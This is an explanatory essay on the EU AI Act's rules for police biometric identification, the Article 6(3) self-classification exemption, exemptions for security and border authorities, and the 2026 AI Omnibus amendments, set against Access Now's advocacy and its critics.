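The police need a national law that permits such searches, a completed fundamental rights impact assessment and an entry for the system in an EU database. They must then get permission from a judge or an independent authority, which has to be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate. The permission must be limited in time, place and the people sought. If the person sought might arrive within minutes, the police can start at once and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything.

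The software then scans every passenger. If it reports a match, officers may not arrest the man on the match alone and have to confirm who he is. Afterwards the police notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products. If he were wanted for shoplifting, they could not run the live search.

The man does not appear, and the next day the police want to search the station's recordings to see whether they missed him. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and regulates it more lightly:

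- Any criminal offence is enough, so the police could also search for the shoplifter.
- They can request authorisation up to 48 hours after starting, without showing that the case was urgent.
- They need no authorisation when they use the software to put a first name to an unknown suspect, provided they have objective facts linking that person to the crime.

The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and here too officers cannot act on a match alone. These rules on recordings will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the European Union postponed them in 2026 along with most duties for high-risk systems. Until then, the police in this example need to follow only national law and the EU's existing data protection rules.

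In both live and later searches, the software examines the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office called the distinction between the two "arbitrary" during the negotiations. The distinction has some basis, since only a live search lets police intercept someone on the spot. But for a protester who fears being identified, a search the next morning is about as bad.

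The boundary is also vague, because a search counts as live if it happens without a "significant delay" and the Act doesn't define that in hours. In January 2025 a coalition of rights groups asked the Commission to set the minimum delay at 24 hours after filming, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The coalition still wanted a full ban on searching recordings.

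### The case for exceptions, and the rules in practice

The police case for live biometric searches rests on urgency. When someone has abducted a child, officers cannot watch hundreds of cameras at once, and a few hours may decide whether the child survives. The Act reflects this reasoning by requiring whoever authorises a live search to consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it. A total ban would rule out the search even if a judge had approved it and it lasted only an hour.

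The signatories of the 2021 letter replied that police already have enough people and technology to keep the public safe. Their better reply is that to search for one abducted child, a city needs cameras and software that can search for anyone, and a later government can change the rules on whom to look for.

The exception for abducted children and imminent attacks is easier to defend than the one for suspects, which also covers old crimes where nobody is in immediate danger. A narrower law could have kept only the first exception.

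Campaigners soon had an example in Hungary, which changed its laws in March 2025 in a way that would permit live facial recognition against protesters, as EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* describes. Attending a banned demonstration is well outside the three exceptions, so using the technology live for this purpose would appear to break the Act. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August authorities have been able to punish violations with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced an enforcement action about a year after the bans took effect.

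The European Commission's guidelines, published two days after the bans began to apply, are not binding. The Commission also wants authorities to assess each case individually, which leaves more room for argument than Access Now's idea of a red line. The 2026 amendments did not change the rules on live identification and emotion recognition.

Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign coalition, concluded in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* that the EU's AI Act "falls far short of the full ban" the coalition had wanted. The Act lets countries leave its exceptions out of national law, and the coalition now hopes to keep them out. In Belgium, for example, two human rights leagues are campaigning for a complete ban on live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on high risk AI comes into force*.

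## The loopholes Access Now sees in the EU AI Act, and the 2026 amendments

Access Now tried to change the AI Act's rules on biometric surveillance, and it also objected to the Act's exemptions for companies, police forces, security services and border authorities. In 2026 it opposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed much of the law.

### From demands to disappointment

In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the Act, Access Now and over 110 other civil society organisations published joint demands. They wanted more bans and a way to add others later, duties for organisations using high-risk systems, more public transparency, and rights to redress for people harmed by AI. Hidvegi said that Access Now's priority was "not to have an EU law on AI", but to have one that protects people's rights effectively. A week earlier, Access Now and the research group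 AlgorithmWatch had warned of a leaked plan by the member states to define AI much more narrowly, which might have left many harmful technologies outside the law.

Parliament partly met these demands. In June 2023 Access Now described Parliament's text as "much-improved" and welcomed the ban on dangerous surveillance, though it added in the headline of its press release that the ban did not cover migrants at the borders. Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states. When it approved the resulting compromise on 13 March 2024, Access Now called the law "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

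This seems too harsh if the final Act is compared with the 2021 demands. The Act lets the Commission propose new bans every year, obliges public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use, and gives people a right to complain to a regulator. But it is considerably weaker than the text Parliament had approved nine months earlier, especially on policing.

### Companies that classify their own systems

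Industry's main gain was Article 6(3). The Act lists sensitive purposes in an annex, Annex III, and normally treats any AI system intended for one of them as high-risk. The list includes hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list escapes this classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, which requires that it do one of four things:

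- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

The company that makes the system decides whether it qualifies. The company has to write down its reasoning and register the system, but it doesn't need a regulator's agreement before selling it. The one firm limit is that a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, health or performance at work.

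The Commission says that software of this kind does not usually influence the substance of a decision, so the full set of duties would be disproportionate. Access Now and eight other groups called the provision "a huge victory for industry lobbyists" in a joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They fear that companies will exempt systems that should be classed as high-risk. Access Now's policy staff had warned of this conflict of interest in 2021.

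A company that sells software to a welfare agency for sorting unemployment benefit applications might call the sorting a narrow procedural task. Whether it is one depends on what the sorting involves.

If the software only decides which case handler receives each application, it is not on the list, according to the draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, so the company would not even have to register it. If the software sorts documents into fixed folders, such as identity papers and payslips, the company can probably use the exemption, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accept this for visa files, as long as the software does not rank documents or label some as more useful than others.

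If the software ranks applicants by urgency or flags some for possible fraud, it is high-risk, even if a case handler takes the final decision, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments. Software that uses personal data to predict who is likely to cheat also profiles people, so it cannot be exempted.

Cases in between are more difficult. For example, the software might divide applications into "simple" and "complex", with the agency deciding simple ones within a week while complex ones wait two months. The company could describe this as sorting documents into categories. The Commission's draft suggests otherwise, because the label affects when people get their money. But nobody has to check the company's description before the agency starts using the software. An authority can ask for the written assessment later if it has a reason to look.

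The exemption is therefore narrower than the word "loophole" suggests, and the rule on profiling keeps many of the worst cases out of it. The objection to self-classification is harder to answer. Companies have also had little official help in classifying their systems correctly. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in July.

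### What the public can find out

The 2024 law required companies that classified their own systems as exempt to make an entry in a public EU database, where outsiders could notice mistakes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. EDRi, Access Now and their partners considered this one of the most dangerous parts of the proposal, because even the authorities might not have known which companies had exempted themselves. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but shortened the entry.

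The table compares the 2024 entry, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, with the Commission's proposal and the current requirements in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Information about an exempted system | 2024 law | 2025 proposal | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, product name and purpose | Public | Not public | Public |
| Which of the four conditions applies | Public | Not public | Public |
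| Short summary of the reasons | Public | Not public | Not public |
| Countries where it is available | Public | Not public | Not public |
| Whether it is still on the market | Public | Not public | Public |
| Full written assessment | Authorities, on request | Authorities, on request | Authorities, on request |

The joint paper objects that the public entry no longer gives the reasons for an exemption. This is mostly right, although the company still has to name the condition it relies on. A journalist who looked up the benefits software would find "narrow procedural task", but no explanation of why the company thinks that condition applies and no list of countries where agencies might be using the software.

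The European Union said the cut would make registration more proportionate and less costly. The saving must be very small, because a company that has already written a full assessment can summarise it in a few minutes and presumably knows where it sells its products.

### Police, security services and borders

The public can see even less about the systems that police and migration authorities use. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Entries there are also shorter. The police, unlike other public bodies, do not have to include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. If a company has exempted a policing system under Article 6(3), the entry does not record which condition the company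 relied on.

Lawmakers presumably wanted to stop suspects and smugglers from learning how the authorities work. That is a good reason to keep technical details and current operations secret, but a weaker one for hiding that a police force has bought a certain type of software, which is often the first thing a defence lawyer or campaigner needs to know.

The Act, including its bans, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The danger is that a government could describe the surveillance of protesters or journalists as a security matter. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, because the Act still covers software that the police also use against ordinary crime. However, the government makes the initial claim that a system is exempt, and security services rarely disclose enough for anyone to challenge it. The exemption follows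 from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, so campaigners could realistically have hoped for a tighter definition but not for its removal.

Access Now has campaigned on migration since at least May 2022, when it complained that the draft Act did not address systems that affect "people on the move". That December, it and its partners asked the EU to protect everyone regardless of migration status. In February 2023 it adopted the slogan #ProtectNotSurveil, also the name of the coalition campaigning on the issue.

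The coalition is concerned that the Act protects migrants less than other people. For example, the police may not use AI to predict, based solely on a profile, that someone will commit a crime, but border authorities may use it to assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter or stay in the EU. The ban on emotion recognition also does not cover asylum interviews.

The Act still regulates lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers and tools for examining asylum applications, which it classifies as high-risk. In general, the Commission argues that the requirements for high-risk systems make them perform accurately and reduce the danger to people's rights, so that authorities can use them in sensitive areas. This argument is reasonable for software that translates documents or searches files, but unconvincing for emotion recognition if the method is unsound. An asylum seeker whom the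 software wrongly marked as lying would also have trouble finding out that the authority had used it.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus as part of a larger package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the member states dealt with it separately from the rest of the package to finish before 2 August 2026, when many of the high-risk duties were due to begin, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They agreed on a text on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

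Its main effect is to delay the high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or welfare, they now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline does not have to comply with the rules unless its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might never have to meet the requirements. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a welfare agency that bought fraud-detection software in 2027 could use it for almost three years before the software had to comply. These exceptions were already in the 2024 law, but the delay gives companies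 another sixteen months to qualify for them.

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. An industrial robot with an AI-based safety system would have had to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. Now it must meet only the machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. The joint paper calls the change "a dangerous carve-out" and blames it on pressure from industry and the German government. Its signatories argue that machinery law deals with physical safety and is badly suited to problems such as bias and worker monitoring.

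This criticism is only partly convincing. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's main technical requirements, including those on data quality and human oversight. Software that evaluates or monitors workers is on the separate list of high-risk uses, so it should remain covered even when it is part of a machine. But the Commission only has to carry over the duties of manufacturers, not the Act's requirement that employers tell their workers before using a high-risk system.

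Several smaller changes also reduce the burden on companies. Businesses with up to 750 employees can use simpler technical documentation, which previously only smaller ones could do. Companies must still support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The Omnibus adds two bans that take effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rules if it sells a system meant to produce such material, or if its general image generator can easily produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks them by deliberately using AI to make such material.

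### Why nine groups wanted Parliament to reject it

In their joint paper of June 2026, EDRi, Access Now and their partners asked Parliament to vote against the whole Omnibus. They objected to how the EU had made the changes as much as to the changes themselves. The Commission had reopened a law that had taken years to negotiate, before its most important duties took effect. It had relied heavily on discussions with industry and had not produced a robust impact assessment. The groups feared that companies would expect to get rid of any obligation they disliked by complaining about it shortly before the deadline.

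They acknowledged that the outcome could have been worse. Companies still have to register exempted systems. Fundamental rights impact assessments are still required, although organisations can now reuse parts of the assessments they make under data protection law. The amendments removed only machinery from the Act's ordinary regime, leaving toys and medical devices under it.

The groups were also uneasy about the ban on sexual deepfakes. They called the harm real and severe, but thought lawmakers had rushed the ban and that its wording might lead companies to remove legal material, including sex workers' content and sexual health information. They also wrote that the ban focused on body parts and identifiable people when the real issue was consent. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the final text, which makes the absence of explicit consent part of the definition.

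Parliament replied that companies could not sensibly comply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions. The technical standards that would show companies how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. If Parliament had followed the nine groups' advice in June, the duties would have begun less than seven weeks later with neither in place. The groups thought the EU should have provided guidance and money for the authorities instead. This would have been a good answer in 2024 or 2025, but by June 2026 it was too late to prevent a confused start. But the EU institutions were partly responsible for the missing preparations, and the people the Act was meant to protect bear the consequences of the delay.

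### Critics who wanted more deregulation

Before the Commission published its Omnibus proposal, the European AI Forum (2025), an industry network, argued that EU law was holding back European AI companies and asked for simpler and more consistent rules. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, reports that when the proposal came out, many people feared for fundamental rights, while others thought it didn't simplify the rules enough. Industry then won the machinery carve-out during the negotiations.

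The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made the most detailed case of this kind in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only bought time. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027. Even a finished standard may be of little use, because the same one is meant to serve hospitals, schools and police forces. She also argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to handle them, and so do not necessarily protect rights. But she praises the ban on sexual deepfakes, because it fixes a specific and demonstrable problem.

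Raposo and Access Now want opposite things from the Act, but they agree that postponing it does not make it clearer. Her argument about complexity also counts against Access Now's proposal to assess every AI system, a requirement the largest companies could meet most easily. However, her examples are mostly about unfinished standards and overlapping authorities, so they support clearer rules more than weaker ones.

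### How much was Access Now's doing?

The most likely advocacy success is the registration duty, which the Commission wanted to abolish but the final law keeps. The joint paper credits "civil society" and "many partners" with pushing hard for this, without singling out any group. It names Access Now as one of four organisations that contributed significantly to the analysis. Access Now was therefore one of the main participants in a campaign that probably helped, but Parliament and the member states may have had their own reasons for keeping the duty.

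The campaign to reject the Omnibus failed. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Some members who abstained may have shared the groups' concerns, but others may have liked the new bans and disliked the delay, or wanted more deregulation.

### The data protection changes still to come

Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the rest of the Commission's package, which would amend the GDPR and other laws, when the AI Omnibus took effect. In the joint paper, Access Now opposes making it easier to use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to develop AI. The AI Omnibus already allows more companies to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The proposed changes would go further by allowing sensitive data to remain in training material when removing it would be impossible or disproportionately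 difficult.

The nine groups also warn that a narrower definition of personal data would weaken the AI Act. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and that definition covers only personal data. For example, if the EU decided that some coded records were no longer personal data, software that used them to evaluate people might no longer count as profiling, and its maker could then try to claim the exemption in Article 6(3).
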